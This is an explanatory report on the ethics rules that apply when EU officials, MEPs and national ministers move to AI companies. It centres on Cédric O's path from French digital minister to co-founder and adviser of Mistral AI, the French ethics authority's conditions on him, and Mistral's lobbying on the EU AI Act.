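# Moves between public office and AI companies during the EU AI Act

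## Which rules apply to a person who leaves public office for an AI company

The revolving door is the movement of people between public office and the companies or lobby groups that the office affects. Several such moves drew criticism while the European Union negotiated its Artificial Intelligence Act and began to apply it. The best documented is that of Cédric O, who was France's digital minister until May 2022 and afterwards a co-founder, shareholder and public-affairs adviser of the French company Mistral AI. Anyone judging such a move first needs to know which office the person held and when they left it. A Commission official, a commissioner, a member of the European Parliament (MEP) and a national minister may all have worked on the same article of the Act, but each is subject to different post-office rules, the duties that still bind people after they leave.

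Critics suspect three harms. Someone who hopes for a job may do the future employer favours while still in office. After the move, they may use inside information or get a hearing from former colleagues that other lobbyists would not get. The European Ombudsman (2025), who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, lists insider knowledge, contacts and the lobbying of ex-colleagues among the risks, and also calls the right to work fundamental. No single rule deals with all three harms. A lobbying ban comes too late to prevent favours done in office, and a duty of secrecy still allows people to lobby their former colleagues.

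Dates matter too, because some of the rules look back over a fixed number of years. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, and in December 2023 its negotiators reached a political deal with the Council, where national ministers vote on EU law. The Act entered into force in August 2024. A code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT) followed in July 2025. The Commission then proposed to amend the Act in a package called the digital omnibus. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), so the amended Act is the law in late 2026.

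### EU staff

Officials who leave the EU civil service are covered by Article 16 of the Staff Regulations, the employment law for EU officials. Under the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they must inform their former institution if they want to take up any occupation, paid or unpaid, within two years of leaving. If the new job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution may forbid it or attach any conditions it thinks fit. The institution must consult a joint committee and give its decision within 30 working days. If it doesn't reply in that time, it is deemed to have accepted the job.

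The European Commission's *Commission Decision on outside activities and assignments* (2018) sets out the detailed procedure for the Commission's own staff. The staff union Renouveau & Démocratie still treated the decision as current in May 2026 in *The OFFICI@L Legal newsletter* (2026). The person must submit a form at least 30 working days before the planned start of the new job and may not begin until the Commission has accepted, expressly or by silence. On the form, they must also declare that they followed the conflict-of-interest rule while negotiating the job. That rule forbids officials to handle a matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. This declaration relies on the applicant's own word, although it is the part of the procedure aimed most directly at favours done in office.

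In weighing a case, the Commission considers:

- whether the job involves files for which the person was responsible
- whether it involves representing outside interests to the institution
- whether the employer is a public authority or a company
- whether the move would cast doubt, in hindsight, on the person's impartiality

It can keep the person away from matters connected with their last three years of work. It can also impose a cooling-off period, a fixed time during which the person may, for example, have no professional contact with former colleagues. Both restrictions end two years after the person leaves.

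Senior officials face a stricter rule. For 12 months after they leave, the institution must "in principle" forbid them to lobby its staff for an employer or client on matters they were responsible for in their last three years of service. The ban covers only the staff of the former institution, so a former Commission director could comply with it and still lobby MEPs and national ministries on those matters.

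Some rules apply only to senior officials, a term the 2018 decision limits to directors-general and directors. Heads of unit, who rank one level lower and often run the drafting of a law, are therefore exempt from the automatic lobbying ban. The duty to publish a yearly list of cases does not cover them either.

Former staff who break the rules can face disciplinary penalties. The main one is that the institution can withhold part of their pension for a time, which is a weak deterrent for a 45-year-old with a new salary. Former staff also have a permanent duty to behave with integrity and discretion in accepting appointments, and not to disclose non-public information that they received in the job.

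Staff who join a company while on unpaid leave for personal reasons remain officials and need permission for the outside work, which the Commission grants for at most 12 months at a time. The Commission cannot approve work that involves lobbying it and could create a conflict of interest. When people move from a company into public office, the Staff Regulations require the institution to check each candidate for conflicts of interest before hiring.

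Many people in the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, are temporary or contract staff. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Information regarding occupational activities of former senior officials* (2025) confirms that Article 16 applies to them by analogy. For two years after leaving, they too must notify their institution before taking a new job, although many joined knowing that their contract would end and they would need another employer.

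The 2018 decision does not cover special advisers, who have separate rules. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) describes a current dispute over those rules, in which four civil society organisations have complained about the Commission's choice of an envoy for industrial AI.

### Commissioners, MEPs and assistants

Commissioners follow a Code of Conduct that the Commission adopted in January 2018. For two years after leaving office, they must give the Commission at least two months' notice of any new professional activity. If the activity relates to their old portfolio, the Commission must consult an Independent Ethical Committee before it decides, and it publishes both the decision and the committee's opinion. During the same two years, former commissioners may not lobby commissioners or their staff for an employer or client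 on matters from that portfolio. Both periods last three years for a former Commission president. In serious cases, the Commission or the Council can ask the EU's Court of Justice to strip a former commissioner of pension rights.

The rules are stricter for people who held the most senior posts, and decisions about them are more public. The Commission publishes its reasons for letting former commissioners take a job, but nothing about similar decisions for former heads of unit.

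MEPs have much more freedom, because they don't need Parliament's approval to take a job after they leave. In April 2023 Parliament's Bureau, made up of its president and vice-presidents, barred former members from lobbying Parliament for six months after their mandate ends. It was responding to Qatargate, the corruption scandal that broke in December 2022 over alleged payments from Qatar and Morocco. After six months, former members may lobby Parliament if they join the Transparency Register, the EU's public register of organisations that lobby its institutions. They give up the access privileges of former members while they lobby.

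Parliament also tightened its code for sitting members in 2023. A European Parliament text of April 2024 lists the resulting disclosures, including gifts, scheduled meetings with lobbyists and, for the rapporteurs who steer a law through Parliament, conflicts of interest and outside input on their files. These rules don't restrict members after they leave Parliament, but anyone who suspects an MEP of doing favours for a future employer can look up any declared meetings between the two.

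MEPs can also work for a company while in office. Seven in ten have outside activities, and roughly a quarter are paid for them, according to Alemanno (2026), *The EU Ethics Body is the next victim of Europe's New Right*.

Accredited parliamentary assistants, who work in Brussels, Strasbourg or Luxembourg, are EU staff, so Article 16 applies to them by analogy and Parliament makes the decisions under it. The assistants whom MEPs hire in their home countries work under national employment law, and no EU rule on jobs after public office covers them.

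### How the Commission applies Article 16

The European Ombudsman has addressed this subject several times. In one decision, written after the current rules took effect in September 2018, it found that the Commission generally complied with the law in practice but could do more to make the rules effective.

According to Freund, a German Green MEP, a much larger inquiry that ended in May 2022 found that the Commission had prohibited only two activities in 100 decisions. *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (2020), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that researches lobbying, reports an even lower rejection rate of 0.62 per cent for Commission officials' requests in 2019.

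These figures suggest that the Commission usually approves contentious moves with conditions, so the protection depends on the enforcement of those conditions. The figures do not prove that the Commission is lax, because many requests presumably concern harmless work, and some officials will never apply for a job that they expect it to refuse.

Emily O'Reilly, the Ombudsman at the time, suggested that the Commission should forbid a job, at least temporarily, if it cannot adequately reduce the risks through restrictions or cannot monitor or enforce those restrictions. She also thought that officials often underestimate the "corrosive effect" of these moves, according to EUobserver's *Watchdog calls for tougher curbs on 'problematic' revolving doors*.

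Two years later, O'Reilly opened a probe after a director in the Commission's competition department left for a private law firm. Schickler (2024) covered the probe in May 2024 in *Commission's 'revolving door' for senior staff may undermine EU interests, Ombudsman says*. O'Reilly wanted the Commission to publish the restrictions it had placed on the director's new work. Johannes Hahn, the commissioner for human resources, replied in September that there was "no legal basis" for doing so, according to Euronews (2024).

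Hahn had a point about the wording of Article 16. The article requires a yearly list of senior cases, subject to data-protection law, and does not mention the conditions attached to each. But rival companies, journalists and other lobbyists are best placed to notice a breach, and they cannot report one if they have never seen the conditions, so the Commission has to police them more or less alone.

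The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission responded to concerns* (2025) records a complaint about another former member of the competition department's staff, who had joined a transnational company. The Ombudsman closed that inquiry in November 2025 and found no maladministration. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman (2026) ended a separate inquiry into EU agencies by telling them to adopt a "robust procedure" for senior staff who move to closely related private jobs, and issued good practice guidelines. The Ombudsman can criticise and recommend, but cannot compel an institution to change a decision.

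### The planned ethics body

A common ethics body was supposed to make these separate rules more consistent, at least for politicians. Eight EU institutions and advisory bodies, including the Commission, Parliament and the Council, agreed in spring 2024 to create it, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament signs up for new EU Body for Ethical Standards*. The body would write common minimum standards for the members of those institutions, with advice from five independent experts. It would not cover staff. The European Commission says the experts could give a view on an individual's written declaration only if an institution asked. Gillot Assayag (2026), in a policy brief, calls the body a significant step but doubts that an advisory body with limited enforcement powers can achieve much.

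The body had still not met by 20 November 2026. In May 2025, Parliament's constitutional affairs committee had voted down the plan to put the agreement into effect (Euronews, *European Parliament blocks new EU transparency rules*, 2025). Alemanno reports that every other participating institution had approved the five proposed experts and that the Irish presidency of the Council wanted a first meeting in December. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group, was blocking a fast-track endorsement. Its lead member on the file, Loránt Vincze, said that the body "cannot be revived".

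In the EPP Group's *Parliament's Committee rejects implementation of extrajudicial body*, Vincze argues that the body would sit outside the courts, violate the presumption of innocence and publicly stigmatise politicians. That objection would be stronger against the design Parliament endorsed in 2021, which had investigative powers, than against the version the institutions signed, which can advise and publish standards. Alemanno, who drafted the earlier design and so is not a neutral observer, argues that the agreement still binds Parliament and that Parliament could be sued for failing to act.

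### One departure, four offices

Suppose a head of unit in the Commission helped draft the AI Act, followed the negotiations until the December 2023 deal, and then worked on the code of practice. She leaves on 31 January 2026. A developer of general-purpose models has offered her a job as head of European policy from 1 April.

She must submit her form by 18 February. The Commission then reviews her last three years of service, back to February 2023. That period covers Parliament's position, the final negotiations and the code, so the new job is clearly linked to her old work, and a policy role at a company that the Act regulates obviously could lead to a conflict of interest. Based on past practice, the Commission will probably approve the job with conditions, perhaps a ban on contact with her old unit for some months. If it has not decided by the start of April, she may start without conditions.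 If she changes employers before 31 January 2028, she must notify the Commission again.

Oddly, if she had stayed until 31 January 2027, her part in the negotiations would have fallen outside the three-year window. The window would have opened in February 2024, after the political deal, and the Commission would have had to base any restriction on her work from then until she left. Her duty of confidentiality would have been the same either way.

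Here is how her position compares with that of other people who leave office on the same day for the same job.

| Office held until 31 January 2026 | Who must approve the job | Ban on lobbying | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of unit | The Commission | Only if the Commission imposes one | Nothing, as a rule |
| Director-general | The Commission | In principle until 31 January 2027, towards Commission staff, on matters from the last three years | The case appears in a yearly list |
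| MEP | Nobody | Until 31 July 2026, towards Parliament | An entry in the Transparency Register, if the former MEP lobbies Parliament later |
| National minister | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |

### The gap for national ministers

Only national law limits what ministers, in the bottom row of the table, may do after they leave office. Article 16 covers EU staff, the two codes of conduct cover commissioners and MEPs, and the Ombudsman can investigate only EU bodies. National laws differ, so two ministers who took part in the same negotiation can face quite different limits afterwards. The lack of a common EU rule matters because the AI Act could not pass without the Council, where national governments bargain and vote, and a minister may know another country's red lines as well as any Commission official does.

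The ethics body is unlikely to close this gap, even if it meets. Gillot Assayag singles out the Council as a source of institutional tension in the body's design. In October 2026, five months after an EU anti-corruption directive entered into force, MEPs adopted a resolution calling for tighter and more harmonised standards on revolving doors (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for landmark anti-graft strategy targeting crime, crypto and lobbying ties*), but it does not bind governments.

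Cédric O was a French minister and never an EU official, so the limits on his move to Mistral AI came from French law. Under that law, France's ethics authority, the HATVP, let him work in the private sector on certain conditions.

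## What the French ethics authority allowed Cédric O to do

O left office on 20 May 2022. On 14 June, the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP) let him set up a consulting company on four conditions. These required him to stay away from his old ministries and colleagues for three years, but did not name any EU institution. The HATVP had few means of checking whether he complied.

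### How the HATVP reviews a move

Under Article 23 of a 2013 law on transparency in public life, former ministers need the opinion of the ethics authority, the HATVP, before they take paid work in a company within three years of leaving office. If they don't ask, the authority's president can open a case. *Douze ans au service de l'intégrité publique*, a report Jean Maïa (2026) wrote as the HATVP's president, describes the procedure. The authority has two months to reply, and silence counts as approval, although it has always answered in time so far. It can approve the job, approve it with conditions or refuse it. The person can contest conditions or a refusal before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

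The HATVP looks first at the criminal risk. Article 432-13 of the Penal Code defines the unlawful taking of interests, which carries up to three years in prison and a fine of €200,000. Former ministers commit this offence if they work for, advise or invest in a private company after doing any of the following in office during the previous three years:

- supervising or controlling the company
- signing a contract with it, or giving an opinion on one
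- proposing decisions about its operations to the competent authority, or giving an opinion on them

The offence also covers firms that share at least 30 per cent of their capital with such a company or have an exclusive contract with it. The three years run from the last relevant act, not from the day the person left office, as France's top criminal court confirmed in September 2023.

There can be a criminal risk without proof of a favour or a bribe, and a small role can be enough. In June 2025 the Conseil d'État accepted that there was such a risk for an official of the French data protection authority who wanted to join a company after helping to inspect its website. The risk existed even if the official had taken part only briefly and had little influence on the findings. The HATVP decides only whether the risk is real, not whether someone would be guilty.

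If the criminal risk doesn't rule out the job, the HATVP assesses the ethical risk. It considers whether the move casts doubt on how impartial the person was in office, and whether their contacts or inside knowledge could interfere with the administration's independence afterwards. Since July 2024 it has also checked for foreign influence.

### The four conditions of June 2022

O filed his first request on 16 May 2022, a few days before he left. He wanted to set up a consulting company and to join the boards of a foundation, France Asie, and an association, SISTA. The board seats were unpaid, so the HATVP had no power to rule on them. It approved the company in the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), on condition that O, in his private work, refrained from:

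1. working for, advising or investing in any private company on which he had acted as minister, in one of the ways that Article 432-13 lists, during the three years before he took the stake (or any company linked to such a firm by capital or an exclusive contract)
2. providing any service, directly or indirectly, to the ministry for public accounts until 6 July 2023, or to the ministries for the economy, finance, local authorities and digital affairs until 20 May 2025
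3. making any approach to those ministries, lobbying included, until the same dates
4. making any approach to serving ministers who had been in government with him, or to people who had worked in his private office or those of certain neighbouring ministers at the same time as him and who still held public posts, for three years after his working relationship with each person ended

The earlier date for public accounts reflects a change in O's job. He had answered to the public accounts minister only until July 2020.

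The HATVP also reminded O that he could never use or disclose non-public information from his time in office, and that he would have to join the French lobbying register if his work met the legal definition. It suggested (*suggère*) that he consult the authority before taking on any client or stake in the digital sector during the three years, whereas the four conditions are worded as things he "must" refrain from.

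The HATVP barred O from investing in companies on which he had acted as minister, not from owning shares in technology companies generally, as people often claim. For the rest of the digital sector, it urged particular caution and made its suggestion. In practice the ban probably ruled out much of the established French industry, since a digital minister deals with so many firms, but it left him free to invest in a start-up he had never dealt with.

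### One refusal and four approvals

In October 2022 O asked to join the board of Atos, a large French digital services group. The HATVP refused in its *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022*. During 2021 the state had granted Atos subsidies for quantum computing, 5G and future networks, and cloud services. O's office had made proposals and given opinions on this funding, and his staff had represented the economy ministry at meetings between ministries about it. The HATVP found a "substantial risk" of the criminal offence and saw no need to examine the ethical risk.

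Maïa's report cites a Conseil d'État ruling of June 2023 on a former digital minister who wanted to join the board of a leading company in the sector. The state had already subsidised the company's group, and the court agreed that the criminal risk was real. The report names neither the minister nor the company, but the facts match O and Atos.

The authority approved O's next four projects, all with conditions. The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-243 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) allowed him to join the strategic council of La Plateforme_Formation, a private digital school, and its *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) allowed him to join the board of Artefact, a digital consultancy. The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) allowed him to join the board of Solocal, a digital services company.

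For Artefact and Solocal, the HATVP set aside the criminal risk because O attested that he had done nothing in office that fell under Article 432-13. For the school, it also mentioned its own inquiries. This procedure and the Commission's share the weakness of relying on the applicant's word, although a false statement about a subsidy or a contract would be fairly easy to expose. The conditions were also lighter than in 2022. They contained only the bans on approaches, which covered O's own former staff but not the other advisers who had worked alongside him.

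The last project was a planned company that would sell educational products and applications, with O as chief executive and 49.5 per cent owner. The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) reimposed the bans on serving his old departments and on taking as clients, or holding stakes in, firms on which he had acted. It found no risk of foreign influence. In May 2026, O described to a parliamentary inquiry what appears to be the same business, which adapts other developers' AI models for education and sells directly to parents.

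### Did the conditions cover Mistral AI?

O's role at Mistral AI began in April 2023 through his consulting company, Nopeunteo, and he advised Mistral until February 2024. The inquiry's chair gave these dates at the May 2026 hearing, which is recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

Mistral's founders set it up eleven months after O left office, so he could not have supervised it, subsidised it or signed a contract with it as a minister. This removes almost all of the criminal risk. The HATVP applied the same reasoning to O's consulting company in 2022 and to his education company in 2024. The offence could still apply if Mistral had the required link, through capital or an exclusive contract, to an older firm that O had dealt with in one of those ways as a minister.

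This result is odd in a fast-moving industry, because a minister who shaped policy for a whole sector can leave and help found a company that benefits from it, but cannot join the board of an established firm like Atos. On the other hand, a minister can hardly have done favours for a company that did not yet exist, and a wider offence might stop former digital ministers from starting any business in the field they know.

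The HATVP does not appear to have published an opinion on Mistral itself, and it is debatable whether O needed one. The 2022 opinion covered only the activity he had described, and he had to submit any new professional activity within three years. O could argue that he had described advising and investing in companies, and that for digital companies the HATVP had only suggested a consultation. But co-founding a company is arguably more than taking on a client, and O did ask for separate opinions before joining the boards of Atos, Artefact and Solocal.

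The HATVP publishes only some of its opinions, so O may have consulted it about Mistral even though no such opinion was published. In November 2023, when he was advising Mistral, the HATVP approved his roles at the school and at Artefact without mentioning Mistral in either opinion.

The bans on approaches applied to O's work for Mistral even with no criminal risk, because they covered all his consulting company's activity. They applied as follows to the people an AI company might want to lobby.

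| Contact before 20 May 2025 | Forbidden? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Officials at the economy or digital ministry | Yes | The third condition lists both ministries |
| A minister who had served alongside O | Yes | Fourth condition |
| A digital minister who took office after O left | Almost certainly | The minister heads a listed ministry |
| The French president | No | The president is not a member of the government |
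| The president's advisers | Only some | The fourth condition covers those who had worked in O's office or the neighbouring ones |
| The European Commission or Parliament | No | The conditions name no EU body |
| Other EU governments | No | The conditions name only French ministries and people |

The list omits the president's office, although O worked there from May 2017 to March 2019, advising the president and the prime minister on the digital economy. The HATVP looks back only three years, and O had left that job more than three years before June 2022.

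The authority's restrictions probably omit EU institutions because the ethical test protects the independence of the public body in which the person served, and O had never served in the Commission. He could therefore discuss the AI Act on Mistral's behalf with the Commission officials who had drafted it, but not with the economy ministry officials working on France's position.

O's seat on the government's generative AI committee, which he joined in September 2023, is harder to classify, and whoever enforces the conditions would have to decide whether they cover it. The second condition forbids him to provide services to the listed ministries as part of his private work, and an unpaid seat on a committee that advises the prime minister doesn't clearly count as that. The HATVP had already found that it had no power over unpaid board seats. But if a member used the committee's meetings to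 press a company's case with economy ministry officials, that would look very much like an approach under the third condition.

### The 2024 file and the 2026 hearing

In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O*. No outcome appears to be public.

When the authority learns of facts that may amount to a breach of its conditions, the law requires it to demand an explanation from the former minister. It must also publish a special report in France's official gazette, with the minister's written observations, and send the report to the public prosecutor. It did so in 2018 in the case of Fleur Pellerin, another former minister. If the file on O had produced such facts, a report should have followed. The authority's silence could mean that it cleared him, found too little to act on or never finished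 examining the file. Its approvals of July and September 2024 don't settle the question, because they cover new jobs and O's conduct in office, not whether he had respected the earlier conditions.

The case came up again on 18 February 2026, when a National Assembly committee questioned Maïa about his reappointment (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2026). Philippe Latombe, the MP who led the questioning, said that some of the HATVP's decisions could seem too permissive. Without naming O, he gave the example of a former digital minister who had become a shareholder and adviser of a well-known French AI company and lobbied the EU institutions for it. He asked whether the rules suited sectors where regulation was new and a former minister might reuse privileged information.

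Maïa replied that the case raised the question of the HATVP's ability to enforce its conditions, and that a new inspection plan was meant to strengthen that ability. He declined to say whether the law was too permissive.

That was only a partial answer, because Latombe had described lobbying of EU institutions, which O's conditions did not restrict. Even the closest monitoring would have found nothing to report. Monitoring matters for the contacts that the conditions did forbid, with French ministries and former colleagues, but those bans had ended nine months before the hearing. Only the permanent duty of secrecy still applied.

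### Weak monitoring and the proposed reforms

In 2025 the HATVP issued 641 opinions on moves between the public and private sectors and attached conditions to 76.7 per cent of them. It refused 3 per cent, down from 5 per cent in 2023, according to Maïa's report. Many of these cases involve ministers' advisers, whose moves the authority must review, so the rates are a poor guide to how it treats former ministers. Maïa also notes that some people drop their plans before asking for an opinion or after seeing the conditions.

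France's Court of Auditors found in a May 2025 report that poor monitoring of conditions, and the lack of any penalty for some breaches, damaged the credibility of the whole system. It recommended that the HATVP check conditions systematically, starting with the most important, and publish more of its opinions.

In *Réponse de M. Jean Maïa au questionnaire*, his written answers to Latombe, Maïa agreed that monitoring should improve but ruled out systematic checks because the HATVP lacked the resources. It received 751 proposed moves in 2024, up from 418 in 2023. Maïa asked for six extra posts for 2026, mainly to handle new duties on foreign influence, but did not get them. The authority has instead set up a small unit to search public sources and will target its checks.

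The authority's legal powers are limited too. It can ask a former minister for explanations and documents, and refusing is an offence that carries up to a year in prison. But it cannot make a ministry or a company answer its questions, or itself fine anyone who breaks a condition. To learn whether O had called an old colleague at the economy ministry, it would have had to ask O, find a public trace of the call, or ask the ministry, which could refuse to answer.

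Maïa argued that employers also have a reason to enforce the conditions, because the HATVP sends them its opinions and they want to protect themselves legally. That safeguard hardly works when someone sets up a consulting company. O was the sole shareholder of Nopeunteo, and the 2022 opinion provides for notifying only him.

In his May 2026 report, Maïa proposed giving the HATVP the right to obtain information from ministries and private companies to monitor compliance with its conditions. This would help it detect the kind of contact that O's conditions banned. He also proposed replacing the 30 per cent capital test in Article 432-13 with a test of whether a move gets around the ban on joining a particular company. Both changes need legislation. Neither would extend the conditions to contact with the EU institutions, so a former minister in O's position could still lobby the Commission from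 the first day in the new job.

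## What Cédric O did for Mistral AI and how it is judged

Mistral AI got a meeting with the head of the European Commission's digital department about two months after the company was founded. O was its public-affairs adviser at the time. No authority has publicly found that he broke a rule by working for the company. Mistral clearly had unusual access for a firm with 22 employees, but it is much harder to show that O's connections changed the AI Act.

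### O's role and his shares

Cédric O told a French parliamentary inquiry that he had co-founded Mistral, and his biography at the Prairie Institute, a Paris centre for AI research, calls him a "non-executive co-founder". A day earlier, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had told the same inquiry under oath that he founded the company on 28 April 2023, and had named only Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix as co-founders, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Mistral’s Three Founders Become First AI Billionaires in France* (2025) also counts three founders, each with at least 8 per cent of the company.

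These accounts are compatible, because O was involved from the start and owned part of the company, but the three researchers ran it. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) reports that the company launched with O and two founders of the health insurer Alan as its other major shareholders. O's shares matter more than his title in judging his lobbying, because they gave him a personal financial interest in the rules he was arguing about.

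O's advisory role, which he held through Nopeunteo, ended in February 2024. By that spring, Audrey Herblin-Stoop was speaking for Mistral as its director of public affairs at a hearing recorded by the Ville de Paris (2025).

The value of O's shares is uncertain. The usual figure is €23 million, which Corporate Europe Observatory's report "Trojan horses" (2024) says the shares have "reportedly" earned him. The report, which argues that Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha did large American companies' lobbying for them, gives no source for the sum and does not say whether O sold any shares.

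The €23 million figure is at least plausible as the paper value of O's stake. A funding round in December 2023 valued Mistral at €2 billion, according to AFP's *French AI start-up Mistral AI raises 385 mn euros* (2023), so €23 million would correspond to a stake of a little over 1 per cent. In that case "earned" is the wrong word, because O would not have made any money from the shares until he sold them. The figure is also out of date. Investors valued the company at €11.7 billion in September 2025, and a later round put it at $24 billion, as reported in Euronext's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. If O kept his stake, it is probably worth several times €23 million, even after new investors diluted it.

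The evidence that O was a shareholder is much stronger. Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* attributes the information to Bloomberg, and the inquiry's chair said it directly to O, who did not object.

### The lobbying of 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose obligations on developers of general-purpose AI models. Around that time, O helped initiate an open letter warning that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". About 150 European companies signed it. Corporate Europe Observatory names two other initiators, René Obermann, who chaired the board of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the venture fund La Famiglia.

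Around the same time, Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission's digital department, to discuss generative AI. Corporate Europe Observatory does not say whether O attended, so the meeting is evidence of the company's access and only indirectly of his.

In September O joined the French government's committee on generative AI, which Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, had set up. Mensch was also a member, as were representatives of Meta, Google, Renault and the software company Dassault Systèmes. O was advising the government on AI while he advised and partly owned an AI company, and French senators criticised the conflict of interest. Since the committee included Meta and Google, the government was not looking for disinterested members, but of the members named here, only O had recently been the minister in charge of the subject.

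President Emmanuel Macron also invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce something based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a sign that the dinner shaped France's position on the AI Act. Polu's post is good evidence that Macron listened to start-ups, but in the quoted text Polu does not specify which announcement he meant, and he was not writing about O.

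That October, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation. After the meeting, Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". In November the three governments proposed that developers of general purpose AI models follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, instead of binding rules.

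The December deal, reached after 36 hours of talks, instead imposed binding transparency duties on general-purpose models and heavier duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the negotiators dropped most of Parliament's other binding obligations, such as checks on fundamental rights, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only existing system above the threshold. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us".

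### Did O change his position?

Corporate Europe Observatory accuses O of reversing his position on regulation. In 2022, as minister, he told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation" and that he would accept different frameworks in the United States and the EU to get it. A year later he warned that the EU's framework would harm its competitiveness.

The inquiry's rapporteur, the Green MP Cyrielle Chatelain, put a similar point to O on 13 May 2026, observing that he had been in government when work on the AI Act began and at Mistral when it ended. O replied that his positions had not changed "one iota" and offered to send her quotations. According to the record published by the Assemblée nationale, he called the original Act very balanced and said that what he objected to had been added in September 2023.

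That date is wrong, at least for the rules as a whole. Parliament had adopted its obligations for model developers in June, and O's open letter attacked the Act that summer. He also seems to contradict himself, because he told the inquiry that the Commission had rushed to regulate large models after Elon Musk's letter on the risks of AI, which La Vie des idées (2025) dates to March 2023. O may have been thinking of the computing-power threshold, which was not in Parliament's June text and which negotiators worked out later in the year. It was the part he complained about most at the hearing.

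The mistake weakens his defence less than it might seem. Even with the correct date, Parliament's obligations came more than a year after he left office, so the dates alone do not show that he turned against a rule he had supported as a minister.

He defends himself by distinguishing between regulating what people do with AI and regulating the models themselves. He told the inquiry that he would accept very strong obligations for risky uses, or for companies with enough users to shape a market, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for large platforms. But he saw no sense in a rule that applied to a powerful model whether someone used it to study clouds or to sell products to children. He borrowed the comparison that the law forbids hitting people with hammers but does not regulate hammers. Chatelain answered that a hammer does not decide where the blow falls.

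Her answer concerns the main argument for rules on models. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that these systems can surprise even their developers, and that biases in the training data are built into them. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may be unable to find or fix such faults, so a law that covered only uses would place the duty on the wrong company. O answered that compliance burdens small developers whatever their models are for. Mistral was one of those small developers in 2023, but O said that by 2026 it had raised enough money for this not to be a problem.

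It is consistent to want strict rules on uses and none on models, and O's New York remark was too general to rule out that he held this view. He also takes some positions against his financial interest. He regrets that the EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk uses, including those involving children, although his own education company would have to comply with them. His emphasis still changed. In 2022 he presented having a different framework from the American one as worth its disadvantages, and in 2023 he signed a warning about the disadvantages of the EU's framework. Even if his views were consistent, he would still have a conflict of interest, since a lobbyist can sincerely believe what he is paid to argue.

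### Was a rule broken, and was the access privileged?

Nothing in the public record shows that O broke a rule. The ethics authority's conditions did not cover the open letter or contact with the Commission, and no known document shows him making the approaches to French ministries and former colleagues that the conditions forbade. Corporate Europe Observatory says the authority had barred him from owning shares in technology companies, which overstates the ban. His seat on the generative AI committee is the most doubtful point.

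Mistral had privileged access to policymakers. Few companies with 22 employees meet the head of a Commission department, dine with a president and have two people on a prime minister's advisory committee, all within a year. O had long known Macron's circle. He was a founding member of Macron's party and treasurer of the 2017 campaign before he became a presidential adviser.

Mistral's access may not have depended on O. Aleph Alpha had at least as much access in Germany, and Corporate Europe Observatory names no former minister working on its behalf. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government as a guest at a cabinet retreat in August. Large American companies also had good access, and Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day.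 In 2023, 78 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with companies or their lobby groups.

A promising national AI company could apparently reach the top of its government in 2023 without hiring a former minister. O certainly knew whom to call, and he may have made Mistral's access quicker or warmer. The groups with reason to complain are the academics and civil society organisations that had neither a former minister nor a promising start-up.

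### Did the access change the law?

O's connections could have changed the Act only if he influenced the French government's position, France persuaded other governments to support it, and together they got Parliament to concede. Corporate Europe Observatory says he played an "outsized role" in France's position. The evidence for this is his closeness to Macron, the timing, and the match between what Mistral wanted and what France demanded.

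France also had its own reasons to want what Mistral wanted. The government was trying to build a technology industry that depended less on American suppliers, a policy O had pursued in office, and Mistral was its best hope in AI. Electron Libre reports that the state investment bank, Bpifrance, took part in both of Mistral's 2023 funding rounds and would not disclose the amount. The government would probably have listened to Mensch even without O's involvement. O's contribution may have been to turn a general wish to protect Mistral into a precise demand about the Act's text, but no published document shows him doing so.

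Germany's position is even harder to attribute to O. In April 2023, the month Mistral was founded, an internal memo in the German economy ministry already recommended that the ministry make itself visible in AI because of the media coverage. Aleph Alpha also lobbied Berlin directly. The company's entry in the German parliament's lobby register dates from 17 August 2023 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). In lobbying papers obtained by the German watchdog LobbyControl, Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate applications rather than models. O made the same argument, and the German government adopted it. Corporate Europe Observatory describes no Italian company with comparable access, so Italy's government presumably had motives that neither start-up's lobbying explains.

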